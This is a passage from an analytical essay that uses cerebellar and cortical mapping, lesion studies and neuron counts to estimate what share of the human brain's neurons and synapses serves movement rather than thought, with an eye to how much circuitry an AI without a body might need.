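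The sum leaves out some of the cerebellum's synapses, such as those that parallel fibres make on its inhibitory neurons. Including them would raise the total, but probably not enough to support the 80 percent figure. Even with the lower count for the cortex, the cerebellum would need 600 trillion synapses to reach that share, twenty times the highest total in the table. The sum also leaves out synapses in the rest of the brain, and including those would lower the cerebellum's share.

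By the same figures, the average cerebellar neuron adds little. The cerebellum has about 160 synapses per neuron, using the middle estimate, while the cortex has about 9,000 by the lower total and 25,000 by the higher one. If most of the brain's computation happens at synapses, and synapses are equally busy everywhere, then counting the whole cerebellum as movement would make movement at most about a sixth of the computation, instead of the four fifths that counting neurons gives.

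### Activity, silence and computation within cells

Some synapses receive spikes more often than others, though, and those take more operations to imitate. Nearly all the cerebellar synapses in the middle estimate are between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, so the cerebellum's share of the operations could be above or below its share of synapses, depending on how often granule cells fire. With 11 trillion synapses in the cerebellum and 150 trillion in the cortex, the cerebellar ones would have to receive spikes about 14 times as often as the cortical ones to account for half of the total operations, and about 54 times as often to account for 80 percent. The brain's energy budget gives an indirect check on whether such rates are plausible.

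Many of the synapses on Purkinje cells may also have little effect. Physiologists once estimated that around 90 percent were silent. In a 2025 review, Masoli and colleagues revised this, mainly from work on mice. They report that about 7 percent of spines have no partner, 15 percent have two heads and respond strongly, and the remaining 78 percent are slow or weak. Whether to leave out the weak synapses depends on what the count is for. They have little influence on the cell at a given moment, but a synapse may be weak because learning has weakened it. An artificial network would ordinarily still store a small number for such a connection and multiply by it.

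The count also treats every neuron as if it adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. This describes granule cells quite well, because they are so compact that their voltage is nearly uniform. Purkinje cells are more complicated. The dendrites of a human Purkinje cell commonly form seven or eight compartments, each with roughly as much dendrite as an entire mouse Purkinje cell, and experiments on mice show that separate compartments can change their responses independently. In the 2024 study's computer models, a human Purkinje cell could handle 51 separate input patterns, compared with 8 for a mouse cell. Many of the models' electrical properties came from rodents, because nobody had recorded the relevant synaptic currents in human cells.

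Extra computation of this kind would raise each Purkinje cell's contribution, but it needn't raise the cerebellum's share, because the large neurons of the cerebral cortex also process signals within their dendrites. It does cast doubt on using one figure for the computation each neuron performs. Simulating whether a granule cell fires might take little more than adding four numbers and comparing the sum with a threshold, while a Purkinje cell or a large cortical neuron might need a small network of its own. An estimate that assigns the same amount of computation to every neuron would then overstate the cerebellum's part in the brain's computation, because nearly all of its neurons are granule cells.

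## Is the cerebellum an organ of movement?

If the whole cerebellum counts as movement circuitry, movement accounts for about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. The main reason to count it that way is that injuring the cerebellum impairs movement. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) lists the usual signs: poorly coordinated movement, stumbles and falls, slurred speech and poor control of the eyes. The neurologist Gordon Holmes described these signs in 1939, and they are easy to see without special equipment.

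Damage to the cerebellum doesn't cause paralysis. Someone with this damage can still reach for a cup, but the hand may overshoot or waver on the way. The commands still get to the muscles, but their timing and strength no longer suit the movement.

### Predicting where the hand is

A long-standing explanation starts from the fact that nerves are slow. Suppose a hand is reaching for a cup at one metre per second, and signals about its position take a tenth of a second to reach the brain. The hand is then always ten centimetres ahead of where the signals place it. If the brain waited to feel the hand arrive at the cup before stopping it, the hand would overshoot by ten centimetres.

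A forward model avoids the delay by calculating the result of a movement from the command that causes it. When the motor cortex sends a command to the muscles, a copy goes to the cerebellum, which combines it with the latest information from the senses:

predicted position = last sensed position + movement expected from the commands sent since then

The brain can act on this prediction immediately and check it when the real signals arrive. It then uses any error to adjust the model, so that the next prediction is better. Mossy fibres could supply the inputs to this calculation, and climbing fibres could supply the error signal.

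The theory accounts for some otherwise puzzling symptoms. Swinging the forearm pushes on the upper arm, so a smooth reach has to allow for that push in advance. People with cerebellar damage have trouble with this and with learning to move in unfamiliar conditions. Diedrichsen, King and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Transform or Multiple Functionality?*, note that a faulty forward model would explain both. The theory also fits Byrnes's suggestion that fast chips might not need a cerebellum. But the evidence for the theory comes mostly from experiments on movement, which can't show whether the cerebellum does anything else.

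### Matching the cerebellum to the cortex

No nerve fibre runs all the way from the cerebral cortex to the cerebellar cortex or back, so a tracer that stays inside one neuron can't show which parts of the two structures work together.

In 2003, Kelly and Strick solved this problem in monkeys by using viruses that spread from neuron to neuron across synapses. They found that the hand area of the motor cortex exchanged signals with two patches of the cerebellum, one towards the front and one towards the back. An area of prefrontal cortex, the association cortex behind the forehead, exchanged signals with the region between those patches. Most of that region belongs to Crus I and Crus II, two lobules that are especially large in humans.

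Buckner, Krienen and colleagues (2011), in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, looked for a similar arrangement in people. They scanned 1,000 adults aged 18 to 35, who lay still with their eyes open, using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that occur when nearby neurons become more active. Even at rest, the signal in each part of the brain drifts up and down, and parts in the same network tend to drift together. The researchers assigned each small cube of the cerebellum to the network in the cerebral cortex that it matched best. They did this for 500 people, then repeated it for the other 500 and got a very similar map.

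As a check, 26 people moved a foot, a hand or the tongue in the scanner. The parts of the cerebellum that responded matched the foot, hand and tongue areas identified from the resting scans.

The areas matched to the motor and touch cortex took up "only a small portion" of the cerebellum. Almost half of the cerebellum matched two association networks. One is the frontoparietal control network, which is active when people plan or switch between tasks. The other is the default network, which is active during rest and remembering.

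In *Spatial and Temporal Organization of the Individual Human Cerebellum*, Marek, Siegel and colleagues (2018) mapped the cerebellum separately in each of ten people, because averaging over many people blurs the boundaries between regions. Each person spent hours in the scanner. A reliable map of one person's cerebellum required about 90 minutes of data free of head movement, twice as much as a map of the cerebral cortex.

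On average, motor and premotor networks took up 19.8 percent of the cerebellum's volume, and association networks 80.2 percent. (Premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex, helps prepare movements.) The control network alone took up 23 percent, although it covers only 10 percent of the cerebral cortex. The motor and premotor networks also covered 19.8 percent of the cerebral cortex, so by this measure the cerebellum is no more an organ of movement than the cortex is.

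Diedrichsen's review of this and similar work puts the core motor networks at 20 to 30 percent of the cerebellum. There are several reasons to suspect that the lower figure is too low:

- Some areas that control the eyes probably count as association territory. Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, found that the cerebellum's main eye-movement region connects with visual and attention networks in the cortex, so matching it to a cortical network would tend to put it outside the motor group.
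- The method forces every cube into some cortical network, even if its main input comes from elsewhere. Marek and colleagues assigned part of the flocculus to the default network, although neurologists know the flocculus mainly for keeping the gaze steady as the head moves.
- The cerebellum also receives a lot of input from the spinal cord, and Buckner and colleagues point out that their comparison with the cortex could not detect it.

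Folding adds an error that could make the percentages too high or too low. According to Diedrichsen and colleagues, the cerebellar cortex would unfold into a sheet about 15 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres long. Separating all its folds requires a scan resolution finer than 0.2 millimetres. The cubes in typical fMRI scans are 1 to 3 millimetres across, so one cube often mixes signals from neighbouring folds. The percentages are therefore shares of volume, which researchers use as a stand-in for surface area.

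### Watching the cerebellum during tasks

Resting scans show which parts of the brain fluctuate together, but not what those parts do. Maedbh King led a 2019 study that tested this directly by giving 24 people a set of 26 tasks, including pressing buttons, moving their eyes, doing mental arithmetic, following a story and recalling events from their own lives. Each participant spent four 80-minute sessions in the scanner and changed task every 35 seconds.

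Together, the tasks activated almost the whole surface of the cerebellum. The researchers divided it into ten regions according to which tasks activated each part. Two regions responded to movements of the left and right hands, one to eye movements, and one to watching other people's actions. The other six responded mainly to attention, language, memory and similar demands. The same boundaries also separated different patterns of response in a new set of tasks, so they didn't depend only on the original tasks.

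Any one set of tasks leaves gaps, though. King's tasks included no foot movements, so the foot area hardly showed up. Nettekoven and colleagues therefore combined seven sets of task data from 111 people in all. They repeatedly built a map from six sets and tested it on the seventh. For each boundary, they checked whether two points on the same side responded more alike than two points equally far apart on opposite sides. The combined map did better on this test than maps built from a single set.

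The final map has four broad domains. Motor regions respond to movements of particular body parts. The action regions beside them respond both when a person moves and when they watch someone else move. A third group responds to many kinds of demanding tasks, such as holding a list of digits in mind, and a fourth responds to social, linguistic and spatial tasks. The researchers left resting scans out of the final map because including them tended to blur the motor regions. The 20 percent figure comes from resting scans, which is one more reason to be careful with it.

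Language is a useful test because speaking involves movement and understanding a sentence doesn't have to. In 1989, Steven Petersen and colleagues compared repeating a noun aloud with saying a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "apple". Both tasks require speech, but finding the verb produced more activity in Crus I and Crus II on the right side of the cerebellum. The team had found this result so unexpected that it left the cerebellum out of its first report a year earlier.

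Later work supports Petersen's result. On the map by Nettekoven and colleagues, one region on the right side responds most strongly to finding verbs. Fiez and Stoodley cite recordings of the brain's magnetic fields which show that the right cerebellum and a left frontal language area closely coordinate their activity while people process language. This pairing fits the anatomy, because most connections between the cerebellum and the cortex cross to the opposite side.

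Fiez and Stoodley also complain of a double standard. If a patch of cerebral cortex becomes active during a language task, researchers readily call it a language area, but they suspect hidden movement when the cerebellum responds to the same task. The complaint seems fair for Petersen's comparison, where both tasks involved speaking. By 2026, *A Digital Anatomical Atlas of the Human Cerebellum at Subfolial Resolution* (Samuelsson, Schmahmann and colleagues) could refer to an "emerging consensus" that the cerebellum has many functions, carried out in different parts of it.

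Researchers agree less about how much these responses matter. In the cerebellum, blood flow follows the activity of mossy fibres and granule cells, and it hardly changes when Purkinje cells fire more or less. Since most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, fMRI is a reasonable guide to what most of the neurons respond to. But the Purkinje cells carry the output, so a region could look active because it receives signals from a language area, even if what it sends back has little effect.

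### Losing part of the cerebellum as an adult

If most of the cerebellum contributes to thought, damage to it should harm thought as well as movement. In 1998, Schmahmann and Sherman described such harm and called it the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Patients have trouble with language, controlling emotion, and executive functions such as switching between tasks and holding information in mind. Marek and colleagues note that the syndrome often follows damage to the side and rear parts of the cerebellum, where they found the control network.

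The dispute is mostly about how large and how common these problems are. Diedrichsen and colleagues write that the cognitive and emotional symptoms of cerebellar damage in adults are often "rather subtle", and Fiez and Stoodley describe the evidence for specific cognitive impairments in adults as mixed. Both groups think the cerebellum is important for cognition, so they had no motive to understate the symptoms.

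Fiez and Stoodley give several reasons why the problems might be hard to detect. Studies often compare patients as a group with healthy people, so patients with damage to cognitive regions are averaged with patients whose damage lies elsewhere. Patients may compensate with the undamaged part of the cerebellum or with other parts of the brain. Most standard tests were designed to detect damage to the cerebral cortex, so they may miss someone who gets the right answer more slowly or with more effort. Similarly, cerebellar damage makes a person clumsy but doesn't paralyse them. In language, it seems to disturb the timing of speech and the processing of sentences without removing the ability to use language.

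These explanations are plausible, but together they make the claim hard to disprove. An adult who scores normally after cerebellar damage might be compensating, or the damaged region might have contributed little. Fiez and Stoodley reply that people often recover their speech after damage to Broca's area, a frontal region of the cortex, and nobody concludes that the area has nothing to do with language. Recovery therefore doesn't prove that a region does nothing, but it does mean that an adult can sometimes do cognitive work without a circuit that normally takes part in it.

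### Growing up without one

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and every well-studied case showed problems with both movement and thought. For this reason, Fiez and Stoodley call it a "neuromyth" that a person can live normally without a cerebellum, a claim for which such cases are sometimes cited as proof. These people generally learned to walk, but late, and their speech was slurred. They were also slow to learn language, and the reports describe low intelligence and poor results at school.

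People born without a cerebellum can learn to walk and talk, if imperfectly, without the four fifths of the brain's neurons that it normally holds. But these cases are weak evidence about what the cerebellum contributes to thought, because there are very few of them and whatever stopped the cerebellum from forming may have affected other parts of the brain too.

In larger groups of children with other malformations of the cerebellum, those with more severe malformations also generally do worse in both movement and cognition. Lasting problems with both are common after premature birth with cerebellar injury, and after treatment for medulloblastoma, a childhood tumour of the cerebellum. Here too, the problems may have other causes, since premature birth can injure the rest of the brain and treatment for medulloblastoma often includes radiation to the head.

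Damage to the cerebellum seems to do more cognitive harm early in life than in adulthood. This is surprising, because the young brain often copes better than the adult brain with damage to the cerebral cortex. Children who lose the whole left hemisphere early in life, for example, can keep remarkably good language. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum helps to set up circuits in the cerebral cortex during certain sensitive periods of childhood, and that those circuits later work largely without it. Damage to the cerebellum would then do more harm before those circuits have formed than after.

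If this is right, normal thinking in an adult with cerebellar damage doesn't show that the person could have learned to think without a cerebellum. Fiez and Stoodley also suggest that the cerebellum helps explain how people learn from so few examples. They contrast this with large language models, which train on more words than a person hears or reads in a lifetime. Nobody has shown that language models need more examples because they lack something like a cerebellum, and they differ from brains in many other ways.

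### One operation or several?

Researchers disagree about what the non-motor regions do. Because the wiring is so similar throughout the cerebellum, Schmahmann proposed that every region performs the same operation, which he called the universal cerebellar transform, on different inputs. If that operation is prediction, a region connected to language areas might predict the next word the way a motor region predicts the hand's position.

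Some evidence suggests that the cerebellum contributes to thought as well as movement. Diedrichsen and colleagues cite evidence that it helps people anticipate the meaning of what comes next in a sentence. In resting scans by Marek and colleagues, slow fluctuations reached every part of the cerebellum roughly 125 to 400 milliseconds after the cerebral cortex. The researchers take this as a sign that the cerebellum adjusts all kinds of cortical activity in a similar way. But the delay is in blood flow, which the two structures regulate differently, so it is weak evidence about what the neurons compute.

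The main difficulty is that the operation becomes vague when theorists apply it to everything. A forward model of the arm has an obvious error signal, because a person soon sees or feels where the hand ended up. It is much less clear what signal could mark "eat" as the wrong verb for "apple" in the cerebellum. Precise timing is another candidate for the universal operation, since people with cerebellar damage have trouble judging short intervals, but finding a verb doesn't seem to need it. Prediction also isn't unique to the cerebellum, because the cerebral cortex makes predictions too.

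Diedrichsen and colleagues propose an alternative to a single operation, "multiple functionality", in which the same type of circuit carries out different computations in different regions. They leave the choice between the two open, and note that in twenty years researchers had made very little progress in comparing theories of a single operation.

The choice between these theories makes little difference to the movement share. Even if the cerebellum evolved a method of prediction for controlling limbs, and some regions now use it to process language, those regions would still serve language. The choice would matter more to an AI designer who wanted to know whether a machine needs that method at all.

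### A movement fraction for the cerebellum

The maps show shares of volume, but the subtraction argument depends on shares of neurons. The two should be close, because the tissue looks much the same throughout the cerebellar cortex. Three definitions of what counts as movement give low, middle and high estimates.

The low estimate, 20 percent, includes only the motor and premotor networks in the ten people whom Marek and colleagues scanned. The middle estimate, 30 percent, is the top of the range in Diedrichsen's review. It makes some allowance for areas controlling the eyes or balance, which the resting scans probably misclassify. The high estimate includes everything outside the control and default networks. Buckner and colleagues matched almost half of the cerebellum to those two networks, which leaves about 55 percent. This is a generous definition of movement because it includes the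 attention networks and the regions that respond to watching other people's actions.

Applied to the 2009 count of 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 86 billion in the whole brain, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Share of cerebellar neurons | Number of neurons | Share of the brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 14 billion | 16% |
| Middle | 30% | 21 billion | 24% |
| High | 55% | 38 billion | 44% |

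The middle estimate, 30 percent, is the most reasonable to use, although choosing it is a judgement. Even the high estimate is far below the 80 percent that comes from counting the whole cerebellum as movement. Even if the non-motor regions do little in adults, as the mild symptoms might suggest, that would not make them part of the system that controls movement.

The shares are much smaller for synapses than for neurons. The cerebellum has roughly 3 to 17 percent of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum together, so its movement regions would have about 0.6 to 9 percent. This assumes that Purkinje cells have similar numbers of synapses throughout the cerebellum, which may not be true. Busch and Hansel found that Purkinje cells with several main branches are more common towards the back and sides of the human cerebellum, where most of the association territory lies. If those cells also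 have more synapses than the others, the movement regions have a smaller share of the cerebellum's synapses than of its neurons.

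## How much of the cerebral cortex is sensory, motor or associative?

The cerebral cortex has at least five sixths of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum combined. So if synapses are the better guide to computation, the share of computation devoted to movement depends mostly on how much of the cortex serves movement. That depends on where the borders between cortical areas lie, and few of them are visible to the naked eye.

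### How anatomists map the cortex

Neuroanatomists divide the cortex into areas by looking for lines where some property changes abruptly. The property may be physical, such as the layering of the cells, the thickness of the cortex or the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. It may also be the pattern of connections with other areas, or the response to certain tasks. Many areas contain a map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points on the retina or the skin, and a new area often begins where one map ends and another starts.

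Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known map of the cortex by hand in 1909. He based it on the arrangement of cells and found about 50 areas in each hemisphere. Later estimates went as high as 200. Most relied on a single property, so a border that didn't show up in that property was easy to miss.

In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) combined all these kinds of evidence. They lined up the brains of 210 healthy young adults by features such as myelin and resting activity, because the folds of the cortex are only a loose guide to where its areas are, and then averaged the scans. An algorithm marked where each property changed most steeply. Two neuroanatomists on the team threw out the artefacts and generally accepted a border only if at least two independent properties changed there. Another algorithm then adjusted the exact path of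 each border.

This gave 180 areas per hemisphere, of which 97 were new. Area 55b, which was already known, shows how the method works. It lies in the frontal lobe, between two areas that help control the eyes. It has less myelin than they do and different connections, and it becomes active when people listen to a story. Any one of these differences might be an accident of the data, but together they are convincing evidence of a border.

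The map also worked well in a separate group of 210 people, where a program trained to recognise its areas found 96.6 percent of them. But in about one person in ten, area 55b was out of its usual place or split in two.

To indicate what each area does, Glasser and colleagues coloured it by how closely its resting activity followed that of early visual areas, early auditory areas, early touch and motor areas, and two groups of cognitive areas. Judged by eye, the regions tied mainly to one sense or to movement seemed to cover "less than half" of the cortex, but the colours shade into one another. For example, one area that responds to moving objects was associated with touch and movement as well as vision.

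Other researchers use resting scans to divide the cortex into a few large networks instead of small areas. *Cortico-subcortical converging organization at rest* uses a common scheme with seven networks: visual, somatomotor (touch and movement), two for attention, limbic, control and default. None is specifically for hearing, and touch and movement share one, so the scheme can't be used to measure how much of the cortex each of these three takes up.

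### Primary areas, or everything with a map

The broad definition of sensory and motor cortex, used so far, counts every area that mainly serves one sense or movement. The strict definition counts only the primary areas, which are the first area that signals from each sense reach and the area that most directly drives the muscles. The two definitions differ most for vision, which has one primary area and dozens of later ones.

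A practical way to apply the broad definition is to look for maps. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* (Sereno, Sood and Huang, 2022) counted a region if its activity followed a moving stimulus in order. Volunteers in a scanner watched a wedge rotate around the centre of their view, listened to sounds that swept up and down in pitch, and moved one body part after another from face to foot. If a patch of cortex contains a map of the visual field, activity should travel across it as the wedge turns.

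The researchers counted 117 such regions in each hemisphere: 57 visual, 34 auditory, 20 for touch and 6 for movement. Together they covered 47 percent of the neocortex. These counts are a poor guide to how much cortex each sense takes up, because auditory areas tend to be small and the researchers split several of the largest visual, touch and motor areas into parts.

The 47 percent figure is consistent with the judgement by Glasser and colleagues that these regions cover less than half of the cortex. It may be too high, because a map doesn't prove that an area mainly serves a sense. The list includes patches of prefrontal cortex, a textbook example of association cortex, whose activity depends on where something is in the visual field. The figure may also be too low, because the scans may have missed small maps. In the owl monkey, a map of a whole quarter of the visual field can be narrower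 than 2 to 3 millimetres, and these scans divided the brain into cubes 3.2 millimetres across. The experiment also didn't test smell or taste.

Separating movement from touch is especially hard. When a volunteer moves a finger, the motor cortex sends the command, and the touch cortex responds to the feeling of the finger moving. Both are active during the same task, so researchers need other evidence to draw the border. Resting scans don't help much, because activity in the two areas fluctuates together. The 19.8 percent of the cerebral cortex that Marek's group assigned to motor and premotor networks probably includes much of the touch cortex, so it is best read as an upper limit for movement.

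These figures suggest that the common estimate that about 30 percent of the human cortex is visual is somewhat high as a share of surface area. If maps cover 47 percent of the surface, and those for touch and movement take up about 20 percent, then about 27 percent is left for vision and hearing together, and vision alone must take up less. This calculation could easily be off by several points, because it combines two methods that draw borders in different places. Thirty percent is more plausible as a share of neurons, because neurons are packed more tightly in visual cortex than anywhere else in the cortex.

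### Where the neurons are

Anatomists long assumed that every square millimetre of cortex had about the same number of neurons beneath it, except in primary visual cortex. To test this, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's brain from front to back into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick. They separated the grey matter from the white matter and counted the neurons with the isotropic fractionator, which turns tissue into a liquid of loose nuclei.

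The number of neurons under each square millimetre of surface ranged from about 20,000 at the front of the brain to more than 90,000 in primary visual cortex. Density by weight varied too. A milligram of prefrontal grey matter had about 18,000 neurons and a milligram of primary visual cortex about 58,000. The researchers grouped the slices into regions:

| Region | Share of grey matter volume | Share of cortical neurons |
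|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal (in front of the corpus callosum) | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| "Dorsal" (the rest of the frontal lobe and nearby cortex) | 32.9% | 27.1% |
| Temporal | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Insula | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| "Parietal" | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| "Occipital" (the back of the brain) | 22.9% | 33.3% |

(The corpus callosum is the thick band of axons that joins the two hemispheres.)

The back of the brain has a third of the neurons in less than a quarter of the grey matter. Part of this contrast arises because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the region for its unusual density. They plotted volume against neuron number, saw that the last 29 slices departed from the pattern of the others, and called those slices "occipital" without using an anatomical landmark. But neurons are more concentrated towards the back regardless of that choice, since the rearmost fifth of the grey matter by mass contained over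 30 percent of the neurons, and the front fifth about 15 percent.

These figures come from one hemisphere of one person's brain. Slicing lost some tissue, which is one reason the total was only 4.63 billion neurons. The researchers assume that every slice lost about the same proportion, which would leave the sensory, motor and associative shares unchanged.

The "occipital" region only approximates visual cortex, which extends into the temporal and parietal lobes. By that approximation, visual cortex has about 5.4 billion of the 16.3 billion cortical neurons in the 2009 count. That is about 6 percent of the whole brain's neurons, within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 10 percent.

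The slices can't be used to estimate the motor cortex's share of neurons, because the "dorsal" region mixes motor cortex with touch cortex and a good deal of association cortex. A better figure comes from the 2023 study of 43 brains by Castro-Fonseca's group. According to Pittella, the frontal lobe had 34 percent of the cortex's neurons, and 15 percent of those were in the primary motor cortex. The primary motor cortex therefore had about 5 percent of cortical neurons.

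The only area-by-area count among these studies is in mice. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, divided the cortex of four mice into 18 areas by matching each slice to an atlas, then counted the cells in each area. Visual areas had 10.7 percent of the cortex's volume and 17.5 percent of its neurons, while motor cortex had 12.2 percent of the volume and 10.1 percent of the neurons. The areas for vision, touch, hearing and movement together covered 44 percent of the surface but had 60 percent of the neurons. A mouse's cortex is organised around its whiskers, so the individual shares don't apply to people, but visual cortex is unusually dense with neurons in both species. Collins's group had earlier found that neuron density in non-human primates was also highest in the visual areas, and lowest at the front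 of the brain.

### More neurons doesn't mean more synapses

Neurons can be packed tightly only if they are small, and small neurons have less room for synapses. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that this difference between areas suits their functions. Vision relies heavily on local computation, while the frontal areas have to combine information from all over the cortex, which takes larger cells with more branches. Pittella similarly describes neurons in association areas as having more synapses and more elaborate dendrites.

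A neuron count therefore makes visual cortex look more important than a synapse count would, and association cortex less so.

If synapses are about equally dense throughout the grey matter, as in the model behind the 400 trillion total, then an area's share of synapses equals its share of volume. The "occipital" region would have 23 percent of the cortex's synapses, compared with 33 percent of its neurons, and the prefrontal region would have 10 percent of the synapses, compared with 7.6 percent of the neurons. Synapse density is unlikely to be exactly uniform, but the assumption is at least consistent with evidence that areas with fewer neurons per milligram tend to have more synapses per neuron.

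### Has association cortex outgrown the rest?

Brodmann estimated that prefrontal cortex makes up 29 percent of the cortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys. For much of the twentieth century, figures like these supported the idea that people think better than other primates because the front of their brain is disproportionately large.

Newer measurements partly agree. Pittella describes a comparison of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 Old World monkeys, in which the ratio of human to chimpanzee prefrontal grey matter was 1.2 and the ratio of human to monkey was 1.9. For the white matter beneath it, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.4. These figures make sense only as ratios of the prefrontal share, which is how *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of the region in monkeys and humans, presents them. Pittella gives them as ratios of volume, but a human brain is at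 least three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a prefrontal cortex with only 1.2 times the volume would take up a much smaller share of the human brain than of the chimpanzee's.

The same review cites work by Smaers and colleagues, who compared prefrontal cortex with the frontal motor areas and primary visual cortex across many primates. In most species, the three regions grew at about the same rate. In great apes, prefrontal cortex grew much faster than the other two, and it grew faster still in humans.

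Other parts of the cortex grew along with prefrontal cortex. Pittella reports that Broca's area and the front of the insula are about six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the primary motor, touch and visual areas are about the same size in both. According to *A Brain for Speech. Evolutionary Continuity in Primate and Human Auditory-Vocal Processing*, recent evidence suggests that prefrontal cortex expanded together with the association areas of the parietal and temporal lobes, and that sensory and motor areas changed less.

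Most of the dissent comes from researchers who count neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. She says modern measurements had already overturned the idea of an enlarged prefrontal cortex, but allows that some parts, such as an area at the very front, may have gained neurons. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the human prefrontal cortex has the same relationship between volume and neuron number as the rest of the cortex outside the occipital region. They find that it differs mainly in its wiring, with the largest fraction of its neurons connected through the white matter.

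Some of the disagreement is about where prefrontal cortex ends. Ribeiro and colleagues count only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, which gives it 7.6 percent of the cortex's neurons. Castro-Fonseca's group counts everything in the frontal lobe except primary motor cortex, including the premotor areas, which gives about 29 percent. The choice of definition alone makes a nearly fourfold difference, which is larger than any difference between species in Brodmann's figures.

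The two sides also answer different questions. Suppose that in all primates the area of association cortex, *A*, grows a little faster than the area of the whole cortex, *C*, so that

*A* = *k* × *C*^1.2

where *k* is a constant and the exponent 1.2 is invented for the example. A species with three times as much cortex would then have an association share about 1.25 times as large (3^0.2). If the smaller species had 17 percent, the larger would have 21. Humans could be exactly where the primate rule puts them and still have the largest share of any primate. So "humans have proportionally more association cortex than monkeys" and "humans have as much as a primate of their size should" can both be true.

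Smaers's claim that humans are well above the line doesn't fit the rule. The two kinds of evidence may be measuring different things, since prefrontal tissue could have expanded because its neurons grew larger and more connected, without a matching rise in their number. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* attributes the growth of the frontal regions to increased connectivity. *The prefrontal cortex* accepts the expansion in size but puts the prefrontal share of cortical neurons at only 8 percent, lower than expected. This seems the most likely way to reconcile the evidence, but the data on neuron numbers come from few brains, and a single human hemisphere can't show what other primates have.

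None of this changes how a living person's cortex is divided, which is what the subtraction argument depends on. But if the reconciliation is right, it is another reason not to rely on neuron counts alone, because they would barely reflect the growth most closely tied to human thought.

### Strict and broad shares

Converting between shares of surface and shares of neurons takes a few more assumptions. Under the strict definition, primary motor cortex has about 5 percent of the neurons. The "dorsal" region it belongs to has about 0.82 times the average density, so it should take up about 6 percent of the grey matter, and roughly the same share of the surface if its thickness is typical. Primary visual cortex covers a few percent of the human cortex. It has 90,000 neurons per square millimetre, against an average of about 49,000, so if we take its share of the surface as a round 3 percent,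 it would have about 5.5 percent of the neurons.

Primary touch cortex can't be larger than what is left of the 20 percent for touch and movement, and primary auditory cortex is small. So by the strict definition, at least three quarters of the cortex is association cortex.

On the broad definition, association cortex is the 53 percent of the surface without maps. Most of it is in the prefrontal, temporal and parietal regions, where neuron density averages about 0.87 times that of the whole cortex, so it holds 46 percent of the neurons. The areas for touch and movement, at the "dorsal" density, hold 16 percent, and those for vision and hearing hold the remaining 38 percent. These estimates could be off by perhaps five or ten percentage points.

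The cortex's movement areas contain only a small share of the brain's neurons. Even 16 percent of the cortex's neurons is about 2.6 billion, or 3 percent of the brain's total, compared with 14 to 38 billion in the movement regions of the cerebellum. But the cortex's movement areas have more synapses than the cerebellum's. If synapses are proportional to surface area, between 6 and 20 percent of the cortex's synapses serve movement. Because the cortex has most of the synapses, the share for the cortex and cerebellum combined must be close to that range. The upper end is a high estimate, since it includes touch and some of the tissue in motor areas also does work unrelated to movement.

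| Part of the cortex | Definition | Share of surface | Share of cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Strict | 6% | 5% |
| Vision | Strict | 3% | 5.5% |
| Association | Strict | At least 75% | At least 75% |
| Movement and touch | Broad | 20% | 16% |
| Vision and hearing | Broad | 27% | 38% |
| Association | Broad | 53% | 46% |

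## Can the circuits for movement be separated from those for thought?

On a map of the cerebral cortex, somewhere between 6 and 20 percent of the surface serves movement. An AI without a body can leave out the equivalent of that tissue only if thinking doesn't depend on it. That condition covers three different claims:

- Movement circuits are inactive while a person does cognitive work.
- An adult who loses the movement circuits can still do cognitive work.
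- A person who never had them could still have learned to do it.

If movement circuits were inactive during thought, an adult could presumably lose them without thinking any worse. But activity doesn't prove that thought depends on them, because a circuit can be active during a task without contributing to it.

### Planning regions inside the motor cortex

The primary motor cortex should be the easiest part of the brain to classify. Starting in the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied small electric currents to patients' exposed brains and noted which body parts moved. Textbooks turned his results into a continuous map of the body along this strip of cortex, with the feet at the top and the mouth near the bottom.

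Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that the motor cortex areas for the foot, hand and mouth alternate with three other regions on each side of the brain. They analysed between 3 and 30 hours of resting scans from each of seven adults. Activity in these other regions rose and fell together, and also with activity in a control network that helps people start actions and keep them directed at a goal. The regions appeared in all seven adults and in averaged scans from much larger studies.

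Two of the seven also performed tasks in the scanner. The in-between regions responded to most of the 25 movements tested, with little preference for any. In another task, a cue showed which hand or foot movements to prepare, and the signal to move followed a few seconds later. Unlike the foot, hand and mouth areas, the in-between regions were more active during preparation than during movement. A preprint by Sadiq and Waugh (2026), *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, reports a similar pattern in healthy adults, with 3.4 times as much activity at the cue as during movement.

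Gordon and colleagues didn't test whether motor cortex helps people reason, although the name they chose, the "somato-cognitive action network", could suggest that it does. In their experiments, "planning" meant getting ready to move a hand or foot a few seconds later, not solving a problem. They also suggest that the network adjusts posture, breathing and blood pressure before an action, which a computer program doesn't need to do.

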